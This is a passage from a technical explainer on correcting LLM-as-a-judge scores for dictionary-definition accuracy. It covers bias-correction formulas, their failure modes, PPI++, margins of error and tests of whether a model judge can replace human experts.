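The raw scores differ by 40 points even though the definitions are the same, so they depend more on the judge than on the definitions. Opus would accept 37.0% of a set in which every definition was wrong, while GPT-5.2 would accept 33.2% of a set in which every definition was right. Comparing raw scores from two studies with different judges could therefore rank the false set higher.

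The correction applies only to the overall score, so it does not tell an editor which definitions to recheck.

### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the judge detects the planted errors at the same rate as the model's real ones. The overall detection rate for Opus, 63.0%, combines 48.4% for deleted phrases and 83.2% for changed words. If half of a model's definitions were correct and all its errors were missing phrases, the formula with *D* = 0.630 would put the correct share at 69%. If all the errors were wrong words instead, the estimate would be 23%.

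Real errors may also be harder to detect than planted ones because models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. Using one model's answers as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models. A closed-book judge could similarly accept a popular misconception that it shares with the model, yet reject an odd word inserted by a program. Planted errors would then make *D* look too high.

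*Mycelium* warns that results on artificial errors do not necessarily carry over to natural ones, but they did in *HalluPeer* (2026). A detector trained on errors planted in peer reviews found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews. However, its false alarm rate was 22.1%, so most of its warnings were probably mistaken.

The acceptance rate can be wrong too. If GPT-5.2 accepted 40% of a model's correct definitions, perhaps because their wording was plainer than the standard's, the corrected score in the example would be 111%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an impossible result shows that the rates do not fit the data. A smaller mismatch, however, would give a wrong score that looked plausible.

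The correction also becomes unstable when *A* + *D* is close to 1, because the formula then magnifies small errors. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had an *A* + *D* of 1.125, so an error of one point in *q* would change the corrected score by eight points. At exactly 1, the judge is as likely to accept a wrong definition as a correct one, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

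Comparisons between models are especially easy to get wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same *A* and *D* for both models put it 33 points behind. These errors arose because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Researchers should therefore measure *A* and *D* separately for each model, which takes twice as many controls when they compare two.

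An alternative called PPI++ starts with an expert's verdicts on a random sample of the model's own definitions. If the expert finds a share *y* correct, the estimate is

*p* = *y* + *λ*(*q* − *q*ₛ)

where *q*ₛ is the share of the expert's sample that the judge accepts, and *λ* is small when the judge is poor. A bad judge therefore has little influence on the result. This was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but on the biology questions it still put Gemma about 14 points ahead, a lead roughly three times too large.

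Adding more judges is less useful than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten automated judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, because the ten made many of the same mistakes.

### Giving a margin of error

A corrected score is uncertain partly because *A* and *D* are estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance. For *n* definitions, *m*₁ correct controls and *m*₀ planted errors, it is approximately

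Var(*p*) = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*²*A*(1 − *A*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*D*(1 − *D*)/*m*₀] / (*A* + *D* − 1)²

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of this. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 100 correct controls and 100 planted errors. The third judge is hypothetical.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | ±30 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ±22 points |
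| A judge with *A* = 0.95 and *D* = 0.90 | ±5 points |
| An expert reads 200 of the 1,000 definitions, with no automated judge | ±4 points |

An expert with time for 200 definitions would do better to read the model's own definitions than to calibrate either of the first two judges. Controls with planted errors cost less than expert verdicts, but even 1,000 of each kind would leave Opus with a margin of about 10 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 90% of the definitions are correct and *A* equals *D*, both must be at least 93% before an automated judge gives a more precise result than the same number of expert verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another set, AlpacaEval.

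Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 controls are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected score in that example is zero, and the interval cannot extend below zero. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

When most of a model's definitions are correct, most of the controls should be correct definitions too, because uncertainty about *A* then has the larger effect. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect controls, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

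Having too few controls of one kind can make an estimate too imprecise to be useful. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error was this large mainly because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

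### Deciding whether a model can replace human judges

Knowing a judge's error rates does not settle whether it is good enough to replace a person, since people make mistakes too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each of at least three people, all of whom judge the same 50 to 100 items. For definitions, the test would work as follows:

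1. Leave out one person. For each definition, compare how well that person and the model agree with everyone else.
2. Calculate the share of definitions on which the model does at least as well as the person, *ρ*ₘ, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, *ρ*ₚ. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether *ρ*ₘ is significantly greater than *ρ*ₚ − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
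4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of them.

The choice of *ε* can decide the result. Suppose that, over 100 definitions, the model does better than one person on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. Then *ρ*ₘ is 0.88 and *ρ*ₚ is 0.92. The model fails against that person if *ε* is 0.1 but passes if it is 0.2, so researchers should choose *ε* before they see the results.

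With three experts and 100 definitions, the test requires 300 expert verdicts. Jung and Gonen used it to check their judge of abstentions. Passing shows only that a judge's verdicts resemble those of the experts in the test. If none of the experts knows a regional word, a model that makes the same wrong guess as they do can pass, so the test needs experts who know the field.

Having everyone judge the same items is often impractical, for example when doctors check medical terms and lawyers check legal ones. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for such cases. Each item still needs at least three human verdicts, but the people can differ from item to item. A program repeatedly replaces one human verdict per item with the model's and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

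About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Success depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on everyday words needs a new test before it checks medical or legal terms. Omar and colleagues recommend the method only when human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Below that, people agree too little for their verdicts to serve as a standard for the model.
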